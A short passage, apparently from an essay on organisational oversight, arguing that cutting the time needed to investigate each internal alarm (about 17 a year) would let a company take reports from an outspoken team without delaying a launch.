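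The time it takes to check an alarm may matter more than either possibility. The original team raises about 17 alarms a year. If each takes a week to investigate, as the three odd runs would, the company needs 17 weeks of someone's time to find three serious problems, and it will be tempted to discourage reports. If better logs and ready-made tests cut each check to an hour, all 17 take about two working days. The company could then handle the alarms from a much more outspoken team, and the researcher could request a check without asking anyone to postpone the launch.
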